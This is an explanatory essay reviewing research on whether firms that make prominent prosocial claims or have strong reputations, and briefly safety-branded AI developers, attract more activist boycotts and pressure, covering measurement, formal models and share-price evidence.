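# Are firms that make prominent prosocial claims more exposed to activist pressure?

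## Firms, activists and public promises: the basic terms and how they are measured

Activist groups often try to change a company's behavior by pressuring it directly, through boycotts, protests or public letters, instead of asking a government to pass a law. Economists and sociologists study how these groups choose their targets. Part of this research is about firms that present themselves as good citizens by publishing pledges and publicizing their gifts to charity.

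King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, concluded from data on corporate boycotts that a virtuous image makes a firm a more likely target. Some scholars think managers cultivate such an image partly to store up goodwill that will deter public attacks. Other researchers disagree with King and McDonnell's conclusion, partly because scholars use the same word, such as "reputation" or "responsibility", for different things.

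### Private politics and its tools

Academics call this kind of pressure private politics. Baron (2003), in *Private Politics*, defined it as conflict that the parties settle without relying on law or government. It is politics because each side is trying to impose its will on the other. Lobbying for a new statute or complaining to a regulator is not private politics, even if the same group is also boycotting the same firm.

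*Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003), an article for general readers, describes a Greenpeace campaign against Coca-Cola in the summer of 2000. The company sponsored the Sydney Olympics, and its drinks dispensers used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that contribute to global warming. Greenpeace called a boycott rather than lobbying the Australian government to ban HFCs. It also published a poster of the company's polar bears sitting on a melting ice cap and urged people to download it and paste it onto Coke machines. Coca-Cola announced that it would stop using HFCs in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens games.

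Boycotts are activists' best-known tool. *Private Politics Daily* (Breitinger and Bonardi, 2016) adds letter-writing campaigns, criticism in the media, sit-ins, blockades and banner-hangs. Activists who own shares can also put a resolution to a vote at the annual meeting, which can draw publicity even if the resolution is heavily defeated. A full campaign includes a specific demand, a threat of harm if the firm refuses and some reward if it agrees. In its 2000 campaign against Citigroup, the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, sent a letter demanding that the bank stop funding the destruction of primary forest and shift its capital from fossil fuels to renewable energy.

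Targeting means choosing a particular firm as the object of a campaign, boycott, protest or shareholder challenge. Most hostile comment about companies is not organized in this way. It is often anonymous and makes no specific demand. A stray online complaint therefore does not count as targeting, although Breitinger and Bonardi argue that such criticism is often the first stage of a campaign.

### Reputation, claims and performance

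A firm's reputation is how favourably outsiders judge it overall, including its products, profits, management and ethics. A prosocial claim is a firm's public statement that it serves social ends, such as a pledge to cut emissions or a press release about a scholarship fund. Social performance is what the firm does on social and environmental matters, whether or not it publicises those actions.

A firm's prosocial claims, performance and reputation can easily differ. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) separates "talk" from "walk" in a grid taken from earlier work by Delmas and Burbano. Some firms talk a lot and perform well. Others perform well but keep quiet about it, which is called greenhushing. Some pollute openly and say little. Greenwashers talk a lot and perform badly. The grid does not include reputation, and any of the four types of firm can have a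 good one. For example, an oil company that never mentions the climate may still be well regarded by other executives because its managers run it well.

If activists target firms because they are famous and respected, cancelling press releases won't protect a firm. If they target claims, a firm might do better not to publicise its good works. And if firms that make prominent claims behave worse than those claims suggest, activists who seem to be punishing claims may be responding to conduct. Sharon Gilad raised this last possibility about King and McDonnell's results in a 2013 review for the law site Jotwell, suggesting that announcements may be a poor guide to behaviour and that activists may see through them.

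### How researchers measure each one

The usual measure of reputation is Fortune magazine's annual ranking of the "most admired" companies. According to Fortune's *Methodology for World's Most Admired Companies (2024)*, the magazine and the consulting firm Korn Ferry started with about 1,500 large companies and narrowed them to the 660 with the highest revenues in their industries. Executives, directors and financial analysts then rated firms in their own industry on nine criteria, one of which is social responsibility. The others include financial soundness, long-term investment value and quality of management.

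According to Korn Ferry's 2016 guide to the method, *FORTUNE World's Most Admired Companies*, raters see only the names of the criteria, without definitions, and the overall score is a simple average of marks from zero to ten. If a firm's mark for social responsibility rose from one to ten and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise by only one point. Customers, ordinary employees and activists have no vote, and companies with modest revenue are excluded however well people think of them.

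Critics have long complained that the ranking mostly records commercial success. Brown and Perry (1994), in *Removing the Financial Performance Halo From Fortunes Most Admired Companies*, showed that earlier financial results heavily influenced the ratings and proposed a way to remove that influence. Flanagan, O'Shaughnessy and Palmer (2011), in *Re-Assessing the Relationship between the Fortune Reputation Data and Financial Performance*, found a far weaker link in more recent surveys. A later study, *Corporate social responsibility behaviors and corporate reputation*, found that financial performance still contributes most to a place on the list, but that some responsible behaviours count as well. A high rank seems to reflect mainly commercial standing, along with some moral approval.

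Activism can also move the ranking. The American retailer Target fell out of the top 50 in 2026, ending a 24-year run. Heimer and DeCarlo (2026), in *Apple tops the 2026 World's Most Admired Companies list*, listed Target's troubles as including poor inventory management, poor customer service, and anger from activists on both left and right over its changing diversity policies. Reputation measured after a campaign has begun may therefore reflect the campaign's effects.

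In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) had no Fortune score for roughly 37 percent of the boycotted firms in their sample. They gave those firms a zero and sorted the rest into tiers numbered one to three. This is a reasonable measure of standing within the corporate world, which is what they wanted, but it ranks a large company with a very low score above a respected one that Fortune never surveyed, so comparisons between ranked and unranked firms partly reflect prominence.

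McDonnell and King measured prosocial claims by counting press releases. They searched PR Newswire and Business Wire, two services that distribute company announcements, for releases in which a boycotted firm associated itself with a good cause in the six months before or after the boycott. They excluded items whose timing the firm did not control, such as news of an award. Firms averaged about 2.4 such releases in the six months before a boycott, though one issued 47.

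Press releases suit a study of boycotts because a firm can issue one quickly and it reaches the same media that cover the boycott. Counting them is a cruder measure of how prominently a firm makes prosocial claims in general. The count gives a donation to a local orchestra the same weight as a promise to remake the business, and it leaves out websites, annual reports, advertising and speeches. It also doesn't show whether a claim was true or related to the activists' complaint.

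To measure social performance, researchers have often used outside ratings, especially those of Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini Research & Analytics (KLD). KLD rated companies for socially minded investors until the financial data company MSCI bought it in 2010. Its environmental ratings were yes-or-no entries for seven possible strengths, such as recycling, and seven possible concerns, such as hazardous waste. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) compared those entries with official records of pollution and penalties for 588 American companies between 1991 and 2003. The concerns summarized past pollution fairly well and helped somewhat to predict future pollution. The strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations.

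Even the concerns had large gaps. KLD had flagged substantial emissions at 81 percent of the 31 firms with the highest total emissions, but at 53 percent of the 32 firms with the highest emissions relative to their sales. Many academic studies then subtract concerns from strengths to get a single net score, so a firm with five of each gets the same score as a firm with one of each.

Switching to another agency would not solve this problem. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six raters, including KLD, on the same 924 companies. The average correlation between their ratings was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. More than half of the divergence arose because the agencies measured the same attribute in different ways. Raters that scored a firm well in one category also tended to score it well in others, so scores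 meant to measure conduct probably also reflect some of the general good impression that makes up reputation.

The choice of rating can change a study's result. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki measured the gap between environmental disclosure and emissions at 200 large European firms and found wider gaps at firms in flagship stock indexes. That difference disappeared when they replaced the disclosure score with a different agency's environmental score for the same firms.

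### Targeting, damage and concession

There are also three distinct outcomes for a firm. Activists may target it. The campaign may then damage its sales, share price or reputation. The firm may also concede, which means changing a policy or practice to meet some or all of the demand. A firm can fare badly on one of these outcomes and well on another, as several of Baron's cases show.

In 1995 Greenpeace activists occupied the Brent Spar, an oil storage installation that Shell UK planned to sink at sea. German drivers boycotted Shell's petrol stations, sales dropped by 20 to 30 percent and in some areas by as much as 40, and Shell gave up the plan. However, according to an article in *Nature* soon afterwards, the environmental impact of sinking the Brent Spar would probably have been minimal, and Greenpeace apologised for its inaccurate estimates of how much oil sludge was on board.

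In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened a national boycott of the brewer Anheuser-Busch unless it placed 15 percent of its bank deposits, wholesale business and purchasing with black-owned firms or black suppliers. In the cities where Jackson was appearing, the company had a black board member hold press conferences about its record on minority hiring and purchasing. The company never reached an agreement with Jackson.

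BP is harder to classify, because its claims may have spared it one campaign but prompted another. In 1997 its chief executive, John Browne, called for action on climate change, and the company set a goal of cutting its carbon dioxide emissions by 10 percent. When Greenpeace and other groups launched a boycott of Exxon Mobil in 2001, their website contrasted Exxon with companies like BP that had accepted the reality of global warming. But activists also brought a resolution to BP's annual meeting calling on it to phase out oil and gas production, which won 7 percent of the vote. A Greenpeace campaigner told the *Wall Street Journal* that BP's green brand had spurred the group to press the company to do what the brand implied. In November 2002 the company left the lobbying group that wanted to open the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to drilling, which was a partial concession at most.

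Researchers reconstruct these outcomes from incomplete records. McDonnell and King searched six national newspapers for the word "boycott" and found 195 boycotts of publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005. They acknowledge that newspapers pay more attention to campaigns against high-profile organisations. If reporters cover boycotts of admired firms and ignore those of obscure firms, admired firms will appear to be targeted more often even if activists choose targets at random.

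Damage is also hard to measure. Several studies of share prices found losses after boycotts, at least one found gains, and Baron calls the evidence largely inconclusive. Some boycotts also aim to damage a firm's image more than its revenue. When the Earth Island Institute organised a boycott of Heinz over dolphins killed in tuna fishing, it aimed to make people associate the killing of dolphins with a company that wanted to be seen as health-conscious and caring. The institute's director did not claim that the boycott would reduce Heinz's revenue much.

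Counting concessions from a list of boycotts and their results leaves out firms that changed course early enough to avoid a boycott. McDonald's, for instance, agreed on ways to reduce its waste in 1991 through a joint task force with the group Environmental Defense. Researchers also have to distinguish concessions from public relations. None of the press releases that McDonnell and King collected from the months after a boycott mentioned the boycott. For example, a firm that responds to a complaint about wages by announcing a gift to a museum has made a prosocial claim but no concession.

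### The competing views

The reputational liability hypothesis is that a good reputation or prominent prosocial claims make a firm more likely to become a target. The rival hypothesis, the reputational halo, is that a good reputation protects a firm from attack or reduces the effects. A third view is that activists choose firms for their size, their visibility and the harm they do, whatever they say about themselves.

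The same disagreement now applies to AI companies. Some, called safety-branded developers, present care about the dangers of AI as a central part of their identity. The most prominent is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Are safety-branded developers more exposed to activist pressure than rivals that promise less?

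## The view that admired and outspoken firms attract more pressure

The main evidence for the reputational liability hypothesis comes from King and McDonnell, who tested it against the halo hypothesis using boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005.

King and McDonnell counted each firm's announcements about social responsibility in the six months before a boycott and recorded its prior reputation. According to Sharon Gilad's review for Jotwell, the risk of a boycott rose with both the number of announcements and the firm's reputation.

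The reputation result did not surprise Gilad, because scholars already knew that social movements target visible, reputable firms to give their campaigns more impact. Gilad found the result for announcements more troubling. If activists concentrate on firms that already invest in responsibility, those firms will probably invest still more, while irresponsible firms will face little pressure to improve.

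### How large is the effect?

King and McDonnell's abstract and Gilad's review give only the direction of the two effects, without coefficients, and neither describes the comparison firms or the control variables. A firm that issues ten press releases about its good works might face only slightly more risk than a firm that issues none, or several times as much.

An earlier article, King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), provides data on firms' reputations but not on their prosocial claims. It compares boycotted companies with the 500 largest public companies in the United States, using a probit regression (a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes) and grouping firms by Fortune reputation tier. Compared with unranked firms, the coefficient was 1.13 for the top tier, 0.36 for the middle tier and 0.06 for the bottom tier. The bottom-tier coefficient was not statistically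 different from zero.

The probit coefficients imply that if an unranked firm had a 1 percent chance of facing a boycott, an otherwise identical firm would have a chance of about 12 percent in the top tier, 2.5 percent in the middle tier and 1.2 percent in the bottom tier. So in these data the extra risk falls mostly on the most admired firms. Firm size made little difference once King had accounted for reputation, although all the comparison firms were very large.

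Newspapers' preference for famous targets probably explains some of this gap, because King's data include only boycotts reported by at least one of five national newspapers. But coverage alone would explain a twelvefold gap only if newspapers were twelve times as likely to report a boycott of an admired firm as one of an unranked firm, which seems too large a difference. King also argues that unreported boycotts matter less because they have little chance of hurting the target. That is a reasonable argument when measuring how much public pressure a firm faces, but it is less helpful for understanding whom activists choose.

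The finding about announcements is less reliable. Activists often make a private demand before they call a boycott, and a firm that has received one may put out more good news in the following weeks. In that case, the campaign would be causing the announcements. Large firms also issue more press releases of every kind and attract more boycotts, so the finding depends heavily on how well King and McDonnell controlled for firm size. King's probit cannot be used to test the finding because it includes no measure of claims, and it also has no measure of how firms actually behaved.

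### Claims raise expectations

One of King and McDonnell's two explanations for their results is that a firm's reputation for responsibility leads people to expect responsible conduct from it. Conduct that falls short is then easier to notice and does more damage to the firm's image. The activist's job is also simpler if the firm has publicly endorsed a standard, because the activist only has to show that the firm is not meeting it, without first persuading people that it should.

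BP's experience with Greenpeace fits this account. In 1997, after BP came out in favor of cutting carbon dioxide emissions, Chris Rose of Greenpeace called the company one of "the good guys in this industry". In August 1998 another Greenpeace campaigner, Matthew Spencer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that BP had tried to put "a green sheen" on itself but was underneath an aggressive company looking for new oil reserves. BP was still the largest oil producer on Alaska's North Slope. Baron thinks BP's chief executive opened the company to the challenge of meeting a higher standard by suggesting that oil companies should accept more responsibility. But Greenpeace might well have opposed a large Arctic oil producer whatever its chief executive had said.

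If expectations are the reason, activists should target firms on the subjects the firms make claims about. A company that advertises its recycling should face more pressure over pollution, but not over the television programs it sponsors. A count of announcements on all subjects cannot test this. The causes of the boycotts King collected also varied widely, with religious grievances accounting for 23 percent, racial discrimination for 13 percent, environmental concerns for 11 percent and labor issues for 10 percent. In 1990, a group called Christian Leadership for Responsible Television boycotted Burger King for sponsoring shows that the group considered violent and anti-Christian. No broken promise seems to have been involved.

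Boycott records also can't show whether the public punishes the same misconduct more when a firm had promised to avoid it. Researchers have studied that question with experiments.

### A famous name brings press coverage

King and McDonnell's other explanation is publicity. Activists want to change a firm's policy, but they also use the firm to reach a wider audience. A campaign against a widely admired company makes a better news story than the same campaign against an obscure one.

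King tested this on 133 boycotts. Some of them had several targets, and his regressions cover 177 pairs of a boycott and a target company. He left out the articles that announced each boycott and counted those that followed, up to six months later or until the company conceded. Boycotts of firms in the top Fortune tier drew 4.4 times as much of this further coverage as boycotts of unranked firms. They drew three times as much as boycotts of bottom-tier firms and six times as much as boycotts of middle-tier firms. (The coefficient printed in the same article, 1.31, actually works out at about 3.7 times the coverage of unranked firms, but the conclusion is the same.)

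King controlled for company size and for how often newspapers had mentioned the company in the previous year, so the result does not simply reflect famous companies getting more coverage in general. Coverage also did not rise steadily with reputation, since firms in the middle tier got no more than unranked firms. King infers that people hold top-ranked firms to a higher standard, and that reporters pay attention when such a firm is accused of wrongdoing. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a summary of the research on the business school's website, instead attributes the extra coverage to admired firms being unusual targets. That is hard to reconcile with King's own probit model, in which admired firms were the most likely targets.

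The numbers behind these multiples are small. The average boycott drew 0.59 further articles and none drew more than six, so being admired may have meant one or two extra stories in the national press. Coverage also depended more on who was boycotting than on which firm they targeted. Boycotts by large organizations got over ten times the coverage of those by informal groups.

However, even a few articles seem to matter to investors. When activists announced a boycott, the share prices of top-tier firms held up better than those of unranked firms, which suggests that investors at first gave admired firms the benefit of the doubt. But for each earlier article about a boycott, returns were about 0.7 percentage points lower when the next story appeared. Admired firms therefore start with some protection, but they are also more likely to attract the kind of attention that weakens it.

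Disney is King's main example. In 1997 the National Hispanic Media Coalition, a large advocacy group, boycotted the company over its poor record of hiring Latino executives. Local politicians backed the boycott, and all the national newspapers in the study covered it. The organizers invoked Disney's family-friendly image to question its commitment to Latino families. Sales stayed strong, but the share price fell 3.48 percent below the expected level during the coverage. Disney eventually announced that it would promote eight Latinos to top executive positions, and the coalition ended the boycott. By contrast, when the gay rights group OutRage boycotted the Ertl Company, a toy manufacturer, after one of its designers publicly disparaged people with HIV, newspapers soon lost interest and the share price appeared unaffected.

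The comparison is suggestive, but Disney was also much larger and faced a better-organized opponent. Its reputation was for family entertainment and had little to do with hiring, so the activists had to stretch that image to cover their complaint. This may not matter much for getting coverage, because an activist who mainly wants publicity can use a firm's good name even if the firm has never made a claim about the issue in dispute.

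### Firms that seem to care look easier to move

A third argument for the liability view is that a firm with a record of caring about social issues looks more likely to give in, because its managers have shown they will spend money on such issues and they have an image to protect. King told the Kellogg School that a company with a high reputation is "better off conceding early" than letting media attention overwhelm it. An activist who believes that managers think this way has good reason to target an admired company, even if that belief is wrong. Top-tier firms in King's data were no more likely to concede than others.

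An activist group can run only a few campaigns at a time, so it has to compare possible targets. One simple way to write down the comparison is:

expected gain = (chance of concession × value of the change) + value of publicity − cost

The value of the change is how much good the group thinks a concession would do. Publicity has a separate value because coverage spreads the group's message even if the firm refuses. The invented numbers below compare a responsible firm with an indifferent one, in arbitrary units.

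| | Chance of concession | Value of the change | Value of publicity | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible firm | 40% | 50 | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| Indifferent firm | 10% | 120 | 5 | 15 | 2 |

The activist does better by choosing the responsible firm, even though the indifferent firm does more harm and a concession from it would be worth more than twice as much. At the responsible firm, a 40 percent chance of a concession worth 50 has an expected value of 20. Adding 20 for publicity and subtracting the cost of 15 leaves 25. At the indifferent firm, a 10 percent chance of a concession worth 120 has an expected value of 12, and adding 5 for publicity and subtracting the same cost leaves 2.

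In this example, either advantage alone would lead the activist to choose the responsible firm. If that firm were no more famous than its rival, its publicity value would fall to 5 and the expected gain to 10, still above the indifferent firm's 2. If it were famous but no more willing to concede, the gain would also be 10. If it had neither advantage, the gain would be −5 and the activist would choose the indifferent firm. The activist would also switch if the harm at the indifferent firm were so great that change there was worth more than 350, or over seven times as much as the change at the responsible firm, assuming a 10 percent chance of concession.

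The liability argument can hold even if activists are fair and care more about harm than about hypocrisy. A group that cares only about reducing harm could still pass over the worst offender because it expects no concessions from that firm. But the argument depends on a large difference between firms in fame or willingness to concede, and it may not hold where one firm does vastly more damage than another.

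### What formal models predict

Economists have worked out more careful versions of this calculation. In the model of Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, an activist backs a demand with a promised reward and a threat of harm. The firm agrees if its profit after the change, plus the reward, is at least as large as its present profit minus the harm. Some firms will respond to such an offer and others are stubborn, and the activist knows only the probability, p, that a given firm is responsive. The activist's expected gain is:

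p × (value of the change − cost of the reward) − (1 − p) × cost of carrying out the threat

A responsive or "soft" firm is an attractive target because the activist is more likely to win and less likely to have to sustain a long fight. This formula does not include publicity, so here softness alone makes a firm a better target.

Firms that are more likely to be responsive also face harsher campaigns. In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, the size of the threat is proportional to p divided by 1 − p, where p is the chance that the firm is responsive. If that chance rises from 20 to 50 percent, the threat becomes four times as large and the demand grows too, but the promised reward stays the same. If rewards and harm cost the activist the same to deliver, the reward is four times as large as the threat when the chance is 20 percent, but only a quarter as large when it is 80 percent. Baron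 and Diermeier conclude that firms have an incentive to build a reputation for toughness.

In the same example, a firm's existing good conduct raises the level of conduct the activist demands, but it doesn't change the size of the improvement or what the activist expects to gain. Responsible conduct therefore makes a firm a better target only if activists take it as a sign that the firm will yield. But responsible firms don't always yield. When Jesse Jackson threatened to boycott Anheuser-Busch in 1982, minorities made up 18 percent of the brewer's employees, and it bought $18 million in goods from minority suppliers. According to Baron, the company believed its minority programs were among the best in the nation, and it decided to fight. Its record gave its managers a defense and made them less willing to concede.

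Good conduct can also keep activists away. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a firm can prevent a campaign by improving before anyone targets it, but only if the activist can commit to leaving it alone afterwards or if the improvement makes some other firm a better target. Otherwise the activist can treat the improvement as the new starting point and ask for more. In *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, Baron (2016) found that activists expect to gain more from attacking soft firms than hard ones, so soft firms have to do more to keep them away. Some soft firms therefore prefer to risk a campaign. Other firms are so hard to hurt that they can ignore activists, although campaigns against their suppliers or distributors may still affect them.

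*Corporate Reputational Dynamics, Private Regulation, and Activist Pressure* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2016) models a firm that improves its reputation by voluntarily reducing some harm, such as pollution. Each further gain in reputation is worth less to the firm, so a firm with a strong reputation tends to make less effort. An activist who damages that reputation gives the firm a reason to increase its effort again. Confrontation, an attack that could set off a crisis for the firm, is more likely where good citizenship matters more to the brand's value.

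But the firm with the best reputation is not always the best target. In *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* (Abito, Diermeier and Besanko, 2019), an activist given a choice between firms in two different industries tended to choose the one with the weaker reputation or the one more sensitive to its reputation. A well-regarded firm is more exposed the more it depends on its good name. This also explains why activists often attack a consumer brand for harm done by one of its suppliers.

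If the two firms are in the same industry, the activist's choice depends on how closely they compete. When their products differ, the activist tends to target the firm already inclined to do more, such as the market leader. When their products are much the same, as in commodity industries, the activist targets the firm inclined to do less. The 2001 boycott of Exxon Mobil rather than BP fits that prediction, since gasoline is close to a commodity.

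The models show that being admired or outspoken can be a liability when activists are rational, but they can't show how common this is. The evidence on whether activists prefer soft targets is also mixed. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argued in *Taking Aim* that activists target the most receptive and the most resistant firms more than those in between. In an online experiment in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, people playing activists favored the firm that regulated itself over the one that cared only about profit. Real activists may also feel loyal to firms that have cooperated, or may want to reward them as an example to others. The simple expected-gain formula leaves out these motives.

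### Hedge funds also single out responsible firms

Some activists object to the things responsible firms are proud of. Life Decisions International, an anti-abortion organization, routinely boycotted companies that had given money to reproductive rights groups. A company that publicizes its giving is easier for such groups to find. Boycotts of this kind would add to any link between prosocial claims and targeting, but they have nothing to do with hypocrisy.

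Another example is activist hedge funds, which buy shares in a company and then press its managers for changes they expect to raise its value. *Why activist hedge funds target socially responsible firms* (DesJardine, Marti and Durand, 2021) examined 506 campaigns in the United States between 2000 and 2016 to test whether firms that do more on corporate social responsibility (CSR) are more likely to attract these funds. According to Institutional Investor's *Activist Hedge Funds Can Smell Greenwashing, Study Finds*, the chance of being targeted rose from 3 percent to 5 percent for companies with CSR scores two standard deviations above the average. That is a large relative increase but a small absolute one, and if the scores follow a bell curve, only about 2 percent of companies score that high.

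The funds' reasons are almost the opposite of an environmental group's. DesJardine told The New York Times, in *Companies that spend on social causes risk hedge fund challenge* (2020), that funds may see CSR spending as a sign of waste and managers not focused on short-term returns. A fund expects to profit if it can get the company to cut back. In Rotterdam School of Management's *Why activist hedge funds are a problem for CSR*, Marti gave the example of Danone, a food company that its chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, had turned into the world's largest "B Corporation", a type of company that balances profit with a social purpose. Marti was disappointed but not surprised when Faber left.

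DesJardine and colleagues use the term "reaction cost" for the damage to a firm when it sends a true message about its good works to one audience, such as customers or employees, and a different audience sees it and reacts badly. This helps explain why firms would make claims even if claims attract activists, since the benefits from the intended audience may outweigh the damage from others.

These results support part of the liability view. Hedge funds do not accuse companies of breaking their promises and have little need for newspaper coverage, so raised expectations and publicity are unlikely explanations. Like social activists, hedge funds conclude that managers who spend money on social causes are not simply maximizing profit and could be pushed to run the company differently, although environmental groups want that spending to rise and hedge funds want it to fall.

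The study by DesJardine and colleagues is better evidence about firms' conduct than about their claims. It treats CSR as a signal, but the reported effect is for companies with high CSR scores, which combine what companies do with what they disclose. A responsible firm that stopped issuing press releases might still attract a fund that looked at its spending. How much a firm stood out did make a difference. The link between CSR and targeting was weaker in industries where high CSR was common, and stronger where a firm's financial communication was vague. Investors who can't tell what a company's social spending is for may be quicker to assume that it is wasted.

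## The view that a good reputation protects a firm

Most of the evidence for the reputational halo is about whether people forgive a well-regarded firm more readily after a recall, lawsuit or accident, and less of it is about whether activists avoid targeting such firms.

### Good works as insurance

Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, argued that good works might be worth money to shareholders because "good deeds earn chits".

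The argument begins with gifts that bring a firm nothing specific in return, such as a donation for a school building. Because no law requires such a gift, people wonder why the firm made it. If they approve of the cause and believe the firm is sincere, they think better of its character. Godfrey calls this store of good opinion moral capital. Both conditions have to hold. People who suspect a firm of trying to buy their favor will think less of it than if it had given nothing.

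AT&T failed to win over either side in a dispute about its donations to Planned Parenthood. In 1990, anti-abortion groups pressed the company to end its long-standing support, and it did. Supporters of abortion rights could conclude that it had never believed in the cause, while opponents had little reason to think it had come round to their view, since it had acted only under pressure.

Godfrey assumes that people judge companies much as the common law judges crimes, which normally require a guilty mind (*mens rea*) as well as a harmful act. If a factory pollutes a river, people want to know whether its managers intended the harm, knew about it or were careless. They can't observe this directly, so they rely on what they know of the firm. Moral capital then works like character evidence in a trial, because it makes an honest mistake easier to believe. People who believe the harm was a mistake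 will punish the firm less, whether through lawsuits, new regulation or boycotts, and its customers and employees will keep more of their trust in it.

A firm can't buy an ordinary insurance policy for trust, partly because nobody can measure the loss and partly because many losses follow from the firm's own deliberate decisions. But Godfrey uses insurance mathematics to work out how much a firm should spend on good works. Let L be the value of the goodwill at risk, *a* the chance of losing it, and A the value of everything else the firm owns. Without protection, the firm's expected wealth is (1 − *a*)(A + L) + *a*A. With full protection costing *p*, it is A + L − *p*. The two are equal when:

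*p* = *a* × L

A firm with a 2 percent annual chance of losing $500 million of goodwill should spend up to $10 million a year on good works, assuming that they protect the goodwill completely.

Godfrey expects moral capital to help most when the rest of a firm's record is hard to judge. The oil company Unocal, for example, was accused of repression over a gas pipeline in Burma. It denied the accusations and pointed to its spending on health care and education in the area. The rest of its record was mixed, since it operated in undemocratic countries but ranked among the best American employers for minorities, so its charity might have swayed people's judgment of it. At Enron the misconduct was plain, and charity could not have helped. Philanthropy that contradicts the rest of a firm's behavior can make things worse, because people see it as hypocrisy.

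### What happens to share prices

Researchers usually test the insurance argument with event studies. They estimate how much a firm's share price would have moved over a day or two without the bad news, and subtract that from the actual movement. The difference, called the abnormal return, is the market's estimate of what the news will cost the firm.

In *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) applied this method to 178 legal and regulatory actions against firms between 1993 and 2003. Social programs aimed at society at large, or at groups the firm did not trade with, had an insurance-like benefit, but programs aimed at trading partners did not. This fits the theory well, since a firm has an obvious commercial motive to treat its customers and suppliers generously, so doing so is weak evidence of its character.

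Minor and Morgan (2011), in *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, studied 184 product recalls by S&P 500 companies between 1991 and 2006, which they found through the *Wall Street Journal* index. They argue that investors and regulators judge how much of each recall was due to bad luck and how much to bad management, and that a firm's record influences this judgment. When Mattel recalled millions of toys in 2007, for instance, the long-run cost depended on whether people blamed the company for failing to supervise its Chinese suppliers.

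Minor and Morgan also distinguish doing good from avoiding harm. A careless manager can copy a competitor's donations and publicize them. Avoiding harm is harder to fake because it means investigating suppliers, finding alternatives and continuing to check on them, so a record of avoiding harm should be better evidence that a recall was bad luck. Minor and Morgan used KLD's ratings to sort firms into four groups and measured abnormal returns over the day of the recall announcement and the day before.

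| Firm's record before the recall | Recalls | Average abnormal return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did good, avoided harm | 19 | +1.10% | 2.97% |
| Avoided harm only | 55 | −0.50% | 4.63% |
| Did harm, no notable good | 83 | −0.90% | 5.86% |
| Did both good and harm | 27 | −2.51% | 8.97% |

For a company worth $20 billion, one percentage point is $200 million. Minor and Morgan conclude that firms with the best records suffer almost no damage to their reputations, and that doing good to make up for harm is worse than doing nothing.

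The averages fall in that order, but the groups are small and returns varied widely within them. The 1.10 percent gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between firms that did only harm and firms that did both isn't either, and the claim that doing good to compensate for harm backfires is based on that difference. The gap of two percentage points between the first and third groups is better supported, though it is barely statistically significant.

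Minor (2015), in *The Value of Corporate Citizenship*, extended the recall data to 2012 and separated responsibility for products, such as quality control and honest marketing, from responsibility to local communities, such as charity and volunteering. After a recall, firms with the highest product ratings kept 2.5 to 3.2 percent more of their value than firms with the lowest, or about $1 billion for the average firm in the sample. High community ratings brought no protection, and firms with middling community ratings did significantly worse.

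This is close to the reverse of what Godfrey and colleagues found. Minor suggests that some firms give insincerely and that investors find out once people start investigating the recall. That is possible, but Minor proposed it only after the data had contradicted the original prediction. The type of event may matter more. A recall makes people ask whether a firm is careful with its products, and a history of strict quality control is better evidence of that than a history of gifts to local schools. Similarly, Minor cites work by Capelle-Blancard and Laguna on 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries, which found that investors punished firms with poor environmental records more harshly.

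Protection may not last, either. HEC Paris, a business school, cites a 2017 study by Shiu and Yang to warn managers that the insurance effect quickly disappears after another bad event. Customers seem only partly forgiving, according to research described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Does Social Responsibility Help Protect a Company's Reputation?*. *The Liability of Good Reputation* found that in the American car industry, a good reputation could worsen the market's reaction to a recall.

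The share price evidence therefore moderately supports the halo view. A record of careful conduct related to the problem probably reduces the fall in a firm's share price, but the evidence that general good works do the same is mixed.

### Firms that join the activists

Evidence on whether firms can avoid being targeted in the first place comes from corporate-sponsored boycotts, an unusual tactic in which a company openly joins an activist group in boycotting a third party, such as another company, an industry or a government. For example, a clothing chain might support an animal rights group by refusing to buy from farms that the group accuses of cruelty.

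McDonnell's *Radical Repertoires* (2016) examined this tactic using records of activist challenges to 300 large companies between 1993 and 2007. The companies that sponsored boycotts tended to be frequent targets that were losing ground to activists, especially if they also had poor reputations. They faced significantly fewer challenges afterward. The Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's *Showing solidarity with social activists may limit boycotts* describes the benefit more narrowly, as a lower chance of being boycotted in the short term.

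A halo probably doesn't explain this result, because many of the sponsors had bad reputations. McDonnell suggests instead that the tactic lets firms co-opt allies among the activists. According to strategy+business, which summarized an early version of the research, companies tended to keep these alliances after the boycott ended. A group that works with a company has a reason not to attack it, even if the public's opinion of the company hasn't changed.

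If companies join activists when they are under unusually heavy attack, the number of attacks would probably have fallen afterwards even if they hadn't joined. The same problem affects any comparison between firms that cooperate with activists and firms that don't, since, as Odziemkowska notes, heavily targeted firms may have the strongest motive to cooperate.

Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024), in *Ripple effects*, dealt with this problem more directly. They studied conflict and cooperation between companies and environmental groups, using differences in the two sides' willingness to cooperate that were unrelated to the level of conflict. Cooperation reduced a firm's conflict with both its partner and other groups. Odziemkowska and McDonnell attribute the effect on other groups to the partner's networks and activists' shared identities. This would mean that the benefits of the alliance extend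 to the firm's relations with groups close to the partner, although the result alone could also be a sign of general goodwill.

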